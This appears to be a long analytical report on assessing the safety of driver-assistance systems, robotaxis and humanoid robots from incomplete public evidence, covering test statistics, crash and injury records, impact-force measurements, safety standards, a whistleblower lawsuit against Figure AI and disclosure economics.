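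These results are compatible, because Tesla's cars were good at avoiding staged obstacles in the European and Chinese tests but bad at keeping the driver involved in the American and European ones. The three programmes tested different software, though, so none of their results measures the FSD that Tesla sells today.

### Objections to the Chinese test

The highway test set off a heated debate in China, and some critics made it a matter of national politics. Dongchedi replied that the results applied only to the scenarios it had tested, not to the systems' overall ability, according to iChongqing. Elon Musk said that Tesla had achieved "the top results" without local training data, but Grace Tao, who runs Tesla's business in China, said that rankings were not the focus.

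A manufacturer whose car did badly could fairly raise two objections. Conditions on a real highway are hard to reproduce exactly, so a car tested at noon may have had an easier run than one tested at dusk. Also, judging by the totals, each car had only one attempt at each scenario.

If all 36 cars were equally good and had a 50% chance of passing each of the six scenarios, about four of them (11%) would pass at least five by luck. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence that a car is better than the rest. Luck is a less likely explanation for two Tesla models sharing the top score and Tesla also leading the urban test.

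### Ten passes out of ten

Small tests say little about how reliable a system is, even when it passes every time. If a car fails a scenario with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. As with the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate |
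|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A car that stops for a dummy child in ten runs out of ten could therefore hit it about one time in four. (The rule of three, an approximation that works best for large numbers of runs, would give 30%.) A car that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is optimistic. Software tends to respond the same way to nearly identical inputs, so ten runs on the same dry morning may reveal little more than one or two would. The tester learns more by varying the speed, angle and lighting between runs. The 26% limit then applies to that mix of conditions.

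A tester needs fewer runs to measure a quantity than to estimate a failure rate from passes and fails. Euro NCAP measures how hard a driver must pull to override the steering by averaging three runs with the system on and three with it off. Three readings that are close together give a usable estimate of the force, but a tester who sees three passes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 60%.

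Failures can be much more informative than passes. If a car hits the dummy in all ten runs, then by the same arithmetic its failure rate in that scenario is at least 74%, which is enough to prove that a hazard exists.

A staged test doesn't show how often the hazard will hurt someone, because the tester created the situation. The fault is urgent if that situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, but it causes a hundredth as many crashes if the situation comes up once every 10 million miles. An insurer needs to estimate that frequency separately, for example from police records of similar crashes among human drivers.

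### Watching vehicles on public roads

Riding in a robotaxi shows how it behaves in ordinary traffic but reveals almost nothing about its crash rate. In 200 five-mile rides, or 1,000 miles, we would expect only 0.004 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers. Riders should count more common events, such as hard braking, blocking a junction or stopping in a traffic lane. If none of the 200 rides includes a red-light violation, the true share of rides with one is probably below 1.5%.

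The main danger is *selection bias*, where the recorded cases differ from the unrecorded ones. Riders will make the software look worse than it is if they film only after something odd has happened, and better than it is if they ride only on quiet Sunday mornings.

To reduce the bias, the assessor should draw the routes and times at random, write them down before the first trip, and report every trip, including uneventful ones. They should also log each refused ride and each detour, since a robotaxi that avoids the hardest junction will have a clean record there. Several people should book under their own names so that the company can't easily recognise the study.

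An assessor can also record vehicles from a fixed location. Suppose a camera near a school records 300 robotaxis reaching a stopped school bus, and three of them illegally pass it. The failure rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. The footage shows both the failures and the opportunities to fail, so the assessor doesn't need the company's mileage. The assessor can use the same footage to calculate a rate for human drivers, who also illegally pass stopped school buses.

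Counting trips may be the most useful thing an outsider can do to assess test trucks. If cameras at both ends of a 200-mile route record ten trips a day, the trucks drive about 2,000 miles a day on that route. An assessor can then compare this minimum mileage with the federal crash file.

Some owners of Level 2 cars log their miles and how often they take over. These logs can cover far more driving than an assessor could afford and may record the software version. But volunteers are often enthusiasts or critics, and how often they take over depends on the roads and their own caution, as California's disengagements did. An assessor can improve the data by enrolling owners in advance and having a camera record every trip for a fixed month.

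### What near-miss videos can show

*SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,119 social media videos from cars with driver assistance. The researchers used a script to search more than 300,000 videos with phrases such as "ADAS crash" (advanced driver assistance systems), then reviewed them by hand. The collection has 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses, and 477 errors that a human driver corrected. For the collisions and near misses, the researchers labelled details such as weather, road type, fault, and when the car began to react. In the collisions, the cars began evasive action an average of 1.07 seconds before impact.

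Near misses are much more common than crashes on real roads, but the collection has 1.7 collisions for every near miss, probably because people are more likely to upload and watch a crash. The researchers also removed footage of people or animals being injured, so some of the worst cases are missing. They counted an event as a near miss only if the assisted car took evasive action, which excludes cars that failed to react but avoided a crash by luck.

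Zhai and colleagues say that their counts of each type of error don't reflect how often it happens on the road, but they are less careful about where crashes happen. The share of crashes on highways is 12.9 percentage points higher for hands-off systems than for systems that need continuous driver involvement. The researchers suggest that hands-off systems may struggle on highways. A simpler explanation is that many of these systems work only on highways, so a larger share of their crashes would happen there.

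It can also be hard to tell whether the system was on. The researchers inferred this from the driver's hands and gaze, the model of car and the video's captions, and excluded unclear cases. But the uploader writes the captions, and a driver who has crashed has a reason to blame the software.

The videos are most useful as a source of ideas for track tests. They show cars braking for no visible reason, missing school zones and failing to yield to emergency vehicles. A tester can reproduce one of these situations, confirm that the system is on, and see whether the car fails again. The researchers list links and timestamps instead of sharing the videos, so an assessor who relies on a clip should keep a copy in case the uploader deletes it.

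### What makes a result out of date

A crash test of a car's frame stays valid as long as the manufacturer builds the car the same way, but a test of its software may be out of date within a month. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists Tesla's poor ratings under software version 2023.7.10, which is more than three years old. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards IIHS reports* (2024) reports that when IIHS published the first ratings, its president said some of the faults might need only "a simple software update". Tesla may have fixed some of these faults since then, or introduced new ones.

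A company can also change its maps, for example by adding a road or lowering the speed at which its cars take a bend, without changing the version number that the driver sees. Cars with the same version number may have different cameras or computers, and a company can switch on a feature for only some customers. Systems with the same product name can differ even more. Dongchedi tested a version of FSD for China, so its result is only indirect evidence about FSD in Texas.

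For a result to stay usable, the tester should record:

- the software version at the start and end of each day, the car's identification number, its hardware, and its map version if the car displays one
- the settings, such as following distance and chosen speed
- the place, date, time, weather and light
- the target, the planned speed and the speed actually reached
- every run, including those the tester abandoned, and the rule for a pass as written before the first run
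- unedited video of the road, the dashboard, and the driver's hands and feet

The last item matters because a light touch on the accelerator can stop some cars from braking, and the company will ask about it. After each update, the tester can repeat a few of the scenarios. If the results don't change, the earlier results are still reasonable evidence. If they do change, the finding should name the version, since "version 12 hit the dummy in all ten runs" remains true after the company fixes the fault.

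### Official tests in Europe

Government testers can go much further than outsiders, but they may not be able to publish what they find. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested Tesla's FSD for more than 18 months before approving it in April 2026. The tests took more than 3,000 hours and 1,000 runs on tracks and public roads, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW also checked Tesla's data and statistics. It concluded that FSD was at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, but said it couldn't always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

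RDW has published one figure from ordinary use, reporting that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the rate Tesla claims for its American customers, we would expect about three major collisions over that distance, with a 5% chance of none. FSD may be doing better on Dutch roads, the cars may have driven part of the distance with it off, or "relevant" may exclude some collisions. RDW now requires safety reports from Tesla monthly instead of annually, and publishing them could show which explanation is right.

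The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, urged other governments not to recognise the Dutch approval yet. In a June letter, ETSC argued that no public evidence showed that Tesla's FSD improved safety or that it added no new risks. Regulators from Nordic countries had raised questions about speeding, winter driving and the product's name, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Auto Bild's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?* reports that seven EU countries now allow the system. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says that member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December.

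Euro NCAP has also moved some of its testing onto public roads this year. Its testers drove a BMW iX3 for 2,000 km through four countries to check how accurately it identified speed limits. The car correctly identified 86% of changes in the limit but had the right limit for 97% of the distance, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, which suggests that most of its mistakes were brief. Companies and critics could each accurately quote whichever figure supports their case.

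### The UN regulation and NHTSA's planned tests

On 24 June 2026, the United States, China, Japan and European countries adopted the first global rules on driverless vehicles, a UN regulation and a parallel *global technical regulation*. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the draft covered how the system must drive and interact with its users, the manufacturer's safety management, testing and safety case, and monitoring after launch. Much of this concerns the quality of the company's own evidence rather than how its cars perform in a fixed driving test. NHTSA would have to write the requirements into its own rules before they could bind companies in the United States.

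NHTSA has begun work on a driving test. On 10 March 2026 it announced a rulemaking on performance requirements for ADS, which it expects to lead to at least one federal safety standard. It plans to start by asking the public which "behavioral competencies" the cars should have and how to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). No proposed test appears to be public yet, so the rulemaking gives assessors no results to use.

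Cars without steering wheels or pedals are hard to test this way. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), NHTSA asked how anyone could check these vehicles against standards written for human drivers. An outsider who managed to buy a Tesla Cybercab would have the same difficulty, because they couldn't drive it into position for a test unless the company provided some other way to control it.

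### Whether companies can tune to a test

Federal law requires a safety standard to be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That is fair to manufacturers, but a company that knows every detail of a test can train its software to pass that test and little else. This concern is plausible, since former Tesla employees told Reuters that the company had specially prepared for public displays.

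Some tuning is harmless or even the purpose of the test. IIHS reports that more than 70% of the 2025 models it evaluated, and more than 77% of the 2026 models so far, did well in a newer crash-prevention test with a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. If manufacturers improved their braking to pass, people on motorcycles benefit. But manufacturers can also earn some points without changing how a car drives. Euro NCAP gives 10 points to a system with "assist" in its name and none to one whose name suggests self-driving. Tesla now calls FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which would probably earn the 10 points. The new name may still help drivers understand that they have to watch the road.

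Fixed tests also miss what happens outside their scenarios. A braking test normally ends at the impact, so it would have missed the dragging in the Cruise crash. A track test of a Waymo's cameras would not have revealed the risk that a remote assistant would make a mistake about a school bus.

Testers can make it harder to tune a car to the test by changing details that shouldn't matter to a good system. If the published speeds are 50 and 120 km/h, they can add runs at 85. They can also change the dummy's clothing, move the test to another road or keep a few scenarios secret until the results are out. NHTSA would struggle to put secret scenarios in a binding standard, because manufacturers have to be able to check their cars against it in advance. Insurers and IIHS don't have that constraint and can change their tests every year.

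## Robots in homes and workplaces

Humanoid and household robots leave fewer public records than cars do. No country appears to require manufacturers of these robots to report injuries the way NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes. General law fills part of the gap by requiring employers to report serious injuries at work and manufacturers to report dangerous consumer products. But those reports may not mention a robot, and many are confidential.

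Of two bills in the US Congress, one would set up a commission on competitiveness, and the other would stop the federal government buying AI-equipped humanoids from certain foreign suppliers, according to The Robot Report. China is closer to binding safety rules. In December 2026 its industry ministry invited comments on plans to write nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety, according to Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). One standard would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter, which would make it much easier to match an injury to a machine. These are proposals to draft standards, so it could be years before any of them binds a manufacturer.

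### What the manufacturers disclose

Figure AI, a Californian company valued at $39 billion, publishes some performance figures. In September it said its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where they had not trained, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Its founder, Brett Adcock, says the company has "well over a thousand" robots on its campus. Neither figure measures safety. A failed trial could mean the robot dropped a towel or fell against someone.

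Figure has also said that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours in a trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina. Even if nobody was hurt, the rule of three would exclude only injury rates above one per 417 hours. American private employers record roughly 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, or one per 87,000 hours. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need about 261,000 robot-hours without an injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would log those hours in 33 days.

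The comparison is rough, because the figure for humans covers every kind of workplace injury, and the number of people a robot hurts depends on how many are near it. Still, a manufacturer with a fleet that size could collect useful data within weeks.

None of Agility Robotics, Tesla, 1X and Unitree appears to publish both its robots' total operating hours and a count of injuries. Agility has announced how many containers its Digit robots moved in a Georgia warehouse, which measures work done rather than harm. Elon Musk promised in November to give an authentic demonstration of Tesla's Optimus within a month or two. 1X has taken orders for a home robot called NEO. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, filed for a $610 million stock market listing, and its prospectus may help an assessor estimate how many of its robots are in use.

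### Where an injury might be on file

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles workplaces and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles products in homes.

| Record | Who reports | Threshold | Why a robot may be hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA severe injury reports | The employer | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | The report names the employer and may say only "machine" |
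| OSHA injury logs | Larger employers in listed industries | Most injuries that need more than first aid | Descriptions are short and rarely name a model |
| CPSC hazard reports | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | A possible substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Normally confidential |
| SaferProducts.gov | Anyone, voluntarily | Harm or a risk of harm | The product may be in an unexpected category |
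| CPSC hospital sample | About 100 emergency departments | A visit involving a consumer product | No brand names |
| EU accident notifications | Mainly the manufacturer | Death or serious harm from a consumer product | The notifications are not public |

Employers have 24 hours to report a severe injury to OSHA and eight hours to report a death. The injured person's employer must make the report, so if a Figure robot severely injured a BMW worker, BMW, not Figure, would have to report it. An assessor should therefore search injury reports for the manufacturer's customers as well as the manufacturer.

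OSHA's downloadable file of severe injuries leaves out states that run their own workplace safety programmes, including California, where Figure has its headquarters, and South Carolina, where it ran the BMW trial. Searching the file for Figure would probably find nothing even if someone had been badly hurt at either site, so the assessor would have to request records from the two states. The Georgia warehouse where Agility's robots work comes under federal OSHA, so a severe injury there should be in the file.

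Inspection records cover more of the country because OSHA's online search includes inspections by both federal and state officials. An assessor can also request the full file, which may contain photographs, interviews and the employer's letters. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors usually cite employers under general rules, such as those on guarding machines or cutting the power before maintenance. Searching only for "robot" will therefore miss cases.

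An injury at Tesla's Texas factory in 2021 shows how much a short description can leave out. An industrial robot that workers had not properly shut down pinned an engineer against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Tesla's injury report listed a "laceration, cut or open wound", a category that would also cover a cut from a box cutter.

Two studies have counted robot-related injuries and deaths in US records. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), by Sanders, Şener and Chen, found 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe injury reports. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents, which caused 66 injuries, and mobile robots were involved in 23, which caused 27. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths by searching the federal census of workplace deaths for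 keywords. Most of these deaths involved stationary robots.

Both counts are minimums, because a search finds only clearly described cases. They also cover a period when almost no humanoids were at work, and the machines involved often stood behind fences. The counts are more useful for understanding how people get hurt around industrial arms, for instance during maintenance, than for estimating how often a walking robot will injure someone.

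### Hazards in consumer products

A company that sells or leases robots to households must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company may first take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt.

The blog Failure First argues that a company can develop a humanoid strong enough to fracture a skull and test it near workers without having to report anything until someone is injured. That is broadly right for a prototype in the company's own building, but wrong for a robot already in customers' homes. Even with a prototype, employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

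The law normally keeps these hazard reports confidential, so outsiders may hear of a problem only when the CPSC announces a recall. A recall notice usually gives the number of units sold and the known incidents and injuries, so an assessor can calculate injuries per robot sold, but not per hour of use. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* reports that the CPSC has no mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots and that the agency's rules assume products stay much the same after they leave the factory. If a robot's software has changed since the sale, the assessor should ask which version was running when each incident happened.

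Since December 2024, the European Union has required manufacturers to notify authorities of serious accidents involving consumer products. The public sees only the alerts that authorities post on the Safety Gate website, which describe the product, the risk and the measures taken. An alert means an authority judged a product dangerous, but a robot may have no alert simply because few people own it.

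### Contact force

*Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide by the German engineering institute Fraunhofer IPA, has the best public measurements of how hard a humanoid robot can hit a person. The institute tested a Unitree G1, a small humanoid (1.32 metres, 35 kg). Researchers made the robot hit a force gauge at least three times in each scenario and averaged the peak forces.

At normal speed, a downward strike of the robot's hand produced about 190 newtons (N). Halving the time the movement took raised the force to about 500 N. The researchers also had the robot walk into the gauge at about 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace for an adult. Those collisions produced forces from 170 N with an elbow to 530 N with the belly.

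The guide compares these figures with the pain thresholds in ISO 10218-2:2025, part of an international standard for industrial robots. For a brief blow that doesn't trap the person, the thresholds are 220 N for the abdomen, 280 N for the hand and 440 N for the thigh. The hardest collision was 2.4 times the threshold for the abdomen. A collision above a pain threshold doesn't necessarily cause lasting injury. Fraunhofer IPA expects people to recover from lighter collisions with the G1, but warns that larger, heavier humanoids could cause permanent injuries.

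### A fall, worked through

A humanoid robot can also fall on someone. Fraunhofer IPA lists this risk but gives no measured force, though a simple model gives a rough estimate of it.

If an object of mass *m* hits a springy surface of stiffness *k* at speed *v*, its kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring. The peak force is:

F = v√(mk)

The spring in Fraunhofer IPA's gauge had a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. For a rigid 35 kg object moving at 1 metre per second, the formula gives 1,620 N, three times the highest force the researchers measured. The robot hit the gauge as if it weighed only 3.7 kg, probably because its joints gave way and most of its body didn't contribute to the initial impact.

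If the G1 topples like a stiff, uniform plank and its head lands on a person lying on the floor, the head hits at about √(3*gh*), where *h* is the robot's height and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a height of 1.32 metres, that is 6.2 metres per second, or 14 miles an hour.

- With the 3.7 kg inferred from the walking tests, the force is about 3,300 N, or 15 times the pain threshold for the abdomen.
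- With a third of the robot's mass (11.7 kg), which is the correct figure for the end of a rigid plank, it is about 5,800 N, or 26 times the threshold.

The real force could be lower if the robot bends its knees or puts out its arms, and a standing adult would be hit earlier in the fall, at a lower speed. A human body also differs in stiffness from the gauge. But even a large error would leave the force well above the threshold. A 70 kg robot 1.7 metres tall would release about 2.6 times as much energy in a fall. An assessor should ask the manufacturer for measured forces from falls as well as arm movements.

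### Stopping, batteries and remote control

An emergency stop can usually make an industrial arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid that loses power may collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The assessor should ask what the robot does when someone stops it, when its battery runs out and when a motor fails. A reasonable answer might be that it lowers itself to the ground before shutting down, with test results showing how long that takes and how often it works.

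Lithium-ion batteries can burn fiercely and are hard to extinguish. San Mateo County, California, has approved rules that include permits for commercial humanoids, and the permit fees could pay for specialised firefighting equipment, according to Humanoid.guide's *San Mateo County approves commercial humanoid robot rules*. Researchers may also be able to use the permits to find out which companies operate humanoids in the county. An insurer should ask who tested the battery, whether the test covered the complete pack, and whether the robot charges unattended.

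Some companies have remote staff guide a robot through tasks its software can't manage. The assessor needs to know how much of the robot's work is done this way, since a good record under remote control is weak evidence about the software. The connection can also fail while the robot is on the stairs or holding a hot pan, so the manufacturer should be able to say how long the robot waits before it reacts to a lost signal and what it does with whatever it is carrying.

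### Standards that don't quite fit

Most existing safety standards assume either a robot fixed in place or a mobile machine that stays upright without power.

| Standard or law | Status in December 2026 | What it leaves open for humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | Does not address the risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 13482, service robots | In force | Expects a design that stays stable in all circumstances |
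| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Draft | Excludes homes and robots steered only by remote control |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08, industrial mobile robots | In force in the US | Its drafters did not have humanoids in mind |
| UL 3300, service and entertainment robots | Published, voluntary | Not written for industrial work |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No published ISO standard for humanoids to support it |

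ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the main gap. When it was proposed, companies were already using balancing robots in industry, but ISO, the international standards body, had nothing published or in development for them. The standard was a committee draft by mid-2026, and Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in 2028. It will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a company that drives its robots remotely could fall outside the standard. Tesla similarly stayed out of California's disengagement reports by remaining at Level 2.

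For robots in homes, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, but a two-legged robot that needs power to stay upright can't easily meet its stability requirement. A manufacturer can borrow suitable requirements from several standards, and Fraunhofer IPA says the manufacturer should explain which ones it has adopted. An assessor should ask for that explanation, because without it "designed to ISO standards" could refer to almost any set of requirements.

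The EU Machinery Regulation will be binding. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that changes to the AI Act's timetable don't delay it, and that a review of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots found none published. Manufacturers will still be able to certify many machines themselves, but they will need an outside body when a machine-learning system that can change its own behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. If the learned software only plans the robot's movements and a conventional circuit stops the robot, the manufacturer may be able to avoid outside review.

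The regulation also requires some safety software to keep records of its decisions for a year. National authorities can demand these records, but the regulation gives insurers and researchers no such right.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate shows that someone checked a particular design against particular requirements. The certifier TÜV Rheinland, for example, offers to assess risks, validate safety functions and evaluate the control systems behind them. None of this measures how often the robot hurts people in use. The assessor should get the full certificate and its annexes, then check:

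- whether the model and hardware version match the robot on sale
- which standard and edition the certifier used, and whether it applied all of it
- whether the certificate covers the whole robot or one part, such as the battery or the emergency stop
- where and how the certifier assumed people would use the robot
- whether a software update requires a new assessment
- whether the certificate appears in the certifier's own database and is still valid

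Fraunhofer IPA found that humanoids had no certified safety functions like those on *cobots*, the industrial arms designed to work beside people. A humanoid could therefore have a certified battery but no certificate covering what happens when its arm hits someone. The CE mark on products sold in Europe calls for similar caution, because it is often the manufacturer's own declaration.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

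The most detailed public allegations about a humanoid robot's safety come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The following is his account unless otherwise noted.

Gruendel had worked on robot safety for more than 20 years when he joined Figure in October 2024. He found that the company had no formal system for reporting incidents and no proper procedures for assessing risk. As Figure turned its attention to homes, he wrote a plan for making its robots safe there. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises the complaint, which alleges that Figure presented a safety plan to investors and cut it back after the funding round closed.

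The complaint also describes impact tests in which the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than twenty times the human pain threshold and, as Futurism reports, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. According to the complaint, a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee, and another came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. The complaint also alleges that Figure dropped plans to certify its emergency stop and removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

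Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints". He had received a raise and a good review a few weeks earlier. He says the company told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court.

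His claims rest on California laws that protect employees who report safety problems. One of them presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, though the employer can rebut that presumption, according to the law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). He is seeking lost pay and punitive damages, among other things. By early December 2026 no court had tested the allegations at trial.

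A verdict may not settle whether the robots were dangerous. Gruendel could win by showing that he reasonably believed Figure was breaking the law and that it fired him for saying so, and Figure could win by proving that it fired him for poor performance. Neither would require the court to decide whether his measurements were right. The impact data would be much more useful to an assessor than the verdict, and might become public if the parties use it in court.

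The two force multiples are at least compatible. Twenty times the abdominal threshold of 220 N is 4,400 N, and laboratory estimates of the force that fractures a skull start at about 2,000 N for a blow to the temple. But a different threshold would give a different force, and estimates for the forehead are about twice as high. An assessor would need the force in newtons, the robot's speed, the part of the robot that struck and the target's stiffness. They should also ask whether customers' robots can move as fast as the one in the test.

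Some of the public record favours Figure. In June 2025 Gruendel wrote on LinkedIn that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first. The post was mainly about batteries, and employees often praise their employers in public, but Figure's lawyers will probably quote it. The allegations also concern Figure 02, and the company has since introduced Figure 03. They justify asking questions about the newer robot but don't show that it has the same faults.

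Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* includes reports of the refrigerator incident among "real-world incidents", and the OECD lists the lawsuit in its AI incident monitor. Both almost certainly go back to Gruendel's complaint. Photographs of the refrigerator or a statement from the employee who was nearby would be new evidence.

### Security findings

Outsiders who can buy a robot can examine its software and network traffic without the company's help. A robotics adviser told The Robot Report that researchers found a *backdoor*, a hidden means of access, in Unitree robots and later discovered that some models were sending data to servers in China without the owner's knowledge. *The FCC Just Banned Chinese Humanoid Robots* (Park, 2026) reports that Unitree's G1 sends sensor data every five minutes. Both accounts are secondhand, so an assessor should find the original research and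 check which models and software versions it covered.

Unauthorised access and unwanted data collection are separate problems. A robot that sends out sensor data threatens its owner's privacy but may still move safely. If an intruder can send commands to a robot, it could hurt people nearby, even if it has passed every mechanical test. The assessor should ask whether network commands can override the limits on speed and force, and whether the emergency stop works independently of the main software.

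On 27 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, citing national security, according to ASIS's *In the Doghouse*. The ban is based on where robots are made, so it is little help in judging whether a particular robot is safe to stand beside. American robots can have security faults too, so the ban is no reason to skip testing them.

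Europe now requires manufacturers of connected products to report certain vulnerabilities and security incidents. According to Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) in *Product Liability and Safety*, that duty began on 11 September 2026, and the full security requirements for new products follow in December 2027. The reports go to authorities rather than the public, but an insurer can ask a manufacturer whether it has filed any, what it fixed, and how many robots still run the old software.

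## Deciding on incomplete evidence: premium, permit or published finding

An insurer has to quote a price, and a regulator has to grant or refuse a permit, even when the evidence is incomplete. A researcher can wait for more evidence, but the public has no published finding in the meantime. All three have to judge how much to infer from a company's lack of published safety data, and then work out how to base a decision on a crash count and a rough mileage estimate.

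### What silence shows

One argument in economics is that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about the number, but may stay silent. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Expecting this, the seller discloses the exact number.

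The robotaxi company with the best safety record would publish first. The best of the rest would then publish to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on until only the worst company was silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and suggests that such models could also describe a firm trying to persuade its regulator.

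The argument makes three strong assumptions: the company has the information, outsiders know that it does, and publishing costs nothing. If publishing helps competitors, a company will publish only when its news is good enough to outweigh that cost. This is the main result of a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, which Zhu (2015) sets out in *Discretionary Disclosure*. If publishing a good safety record would save a company $600,000 in premiums but give its rivals information worth $1 million, the company would stay silent. The risk that an injured person's lawyer will quote the figures discourages publishing in the same way.

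*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers might withhold even information that is no use to competitors. One reason is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have it, so a company with bad data can pass for one with no data. A driver-assistance company could plausibly lack the data, since Ford took a month to learn of a fatal crash involving its own system.

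An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose half of all developers have poor safety records. If 60% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones publish their mileage, then 69% of those that don't publish have poor records (90 out of every 130). But if costs and legal worries reduce those shares to 20% and 5%, the figure is 54%. That is close to the 50% for all developers, so not publishing is almost no evidence of a poor record.

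The assessor should therefore consider each missing item separately. A robotaxi company certainly knows its mileage, and publishing the total reveals little to competitors, so silence about mileage is more suspicious than silence about crashes by software version. Refusing to give an insurer the data is more suspicious still, because the insurer can promise confidentiality, which removes most of the commercial reason to withhold it.

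Tesla's crash narratives provide a rough test of the theory. Tesla withheld all 17, and about half of the accounts that Electrek listed described collisions caused by other road users or a dog, although the theory, taken literally, implies that every withheld narrative was damning. Because Tesla had withheld every narrative, readers could not infer anything about a particular crash from its redaction. If Tesla had published ten and withheld seven, the seven would have deserved suspicion.

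The narratives did contain some bad news, since remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. In July 2026 Electrek reported a third such crash, in Houston, among 22 Tesla reports. This is only one company's release, but it is consistent with the view that companies that publish nothing are often withholding both good and bad news.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. An assessor can treat partial disclosure, such as a press release with three flattering statistics, the same way.

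### Grading the sources

The weight a source deserves depends partly on how easily the company can influence it. The grades below are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Source | What it can establish | How easily the company can shape it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests and roadside counts | That a fault exists, and how often it appears in the conditions observed | With difficulty, unless it recognises the testers | Days to weeks, but updates soon make results out of date |
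| Police reports and notices | What happened in one crash or violation | With difficulty | Days to months |
| Court records | What the company knew, and when | With difficulty after a court order, but it can settle to keep them private | Years |
| Former employees | Internal practices, and which records to request | With difficulty, though it can discourage them from speaking | Months to years |
| Liability insurance claims | How often crashes lead to compensation | Somewhat, by settling before anyone files a claim | Months to years |
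| Federal investigations and recalls | That a fault exists, and sometimes its cause | Somewhat, since it supplies much of the data | Months to years |
| State mileage and test records | Exposure, and one company's trend | Somewhat, by choosing where to test and what to call a failure | One to three months to reach the state, longer to reach the public |
| Workplace and product injury records | That an injury happened | Somewhat, though an employer often files the report | Hours or days to file, often months to publish |
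| Federal crash reports | The number and type of reported crashes | Easily in the narrative, less so in the fixed fields | Days to weeks to file, then until the next monthly release |
| Patents | That engineers had identified a hazard | Easily | Usually 18 months |
| The company's own statistics | Which claims to test | Very easily | Whenever the company chooses |

A low-ranked source can still be decisive when it counts against the company, because a company has no obvious reason to invent a crash.

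### One company, two mileages

Suppose a robotaxi company has had three police-reportable crashes and won't say how far its cars have driven. An assessor estimates from its fleet size and ride counts that they have driven between 0.5 million and 2 million miles. The numbers in this example are invented.

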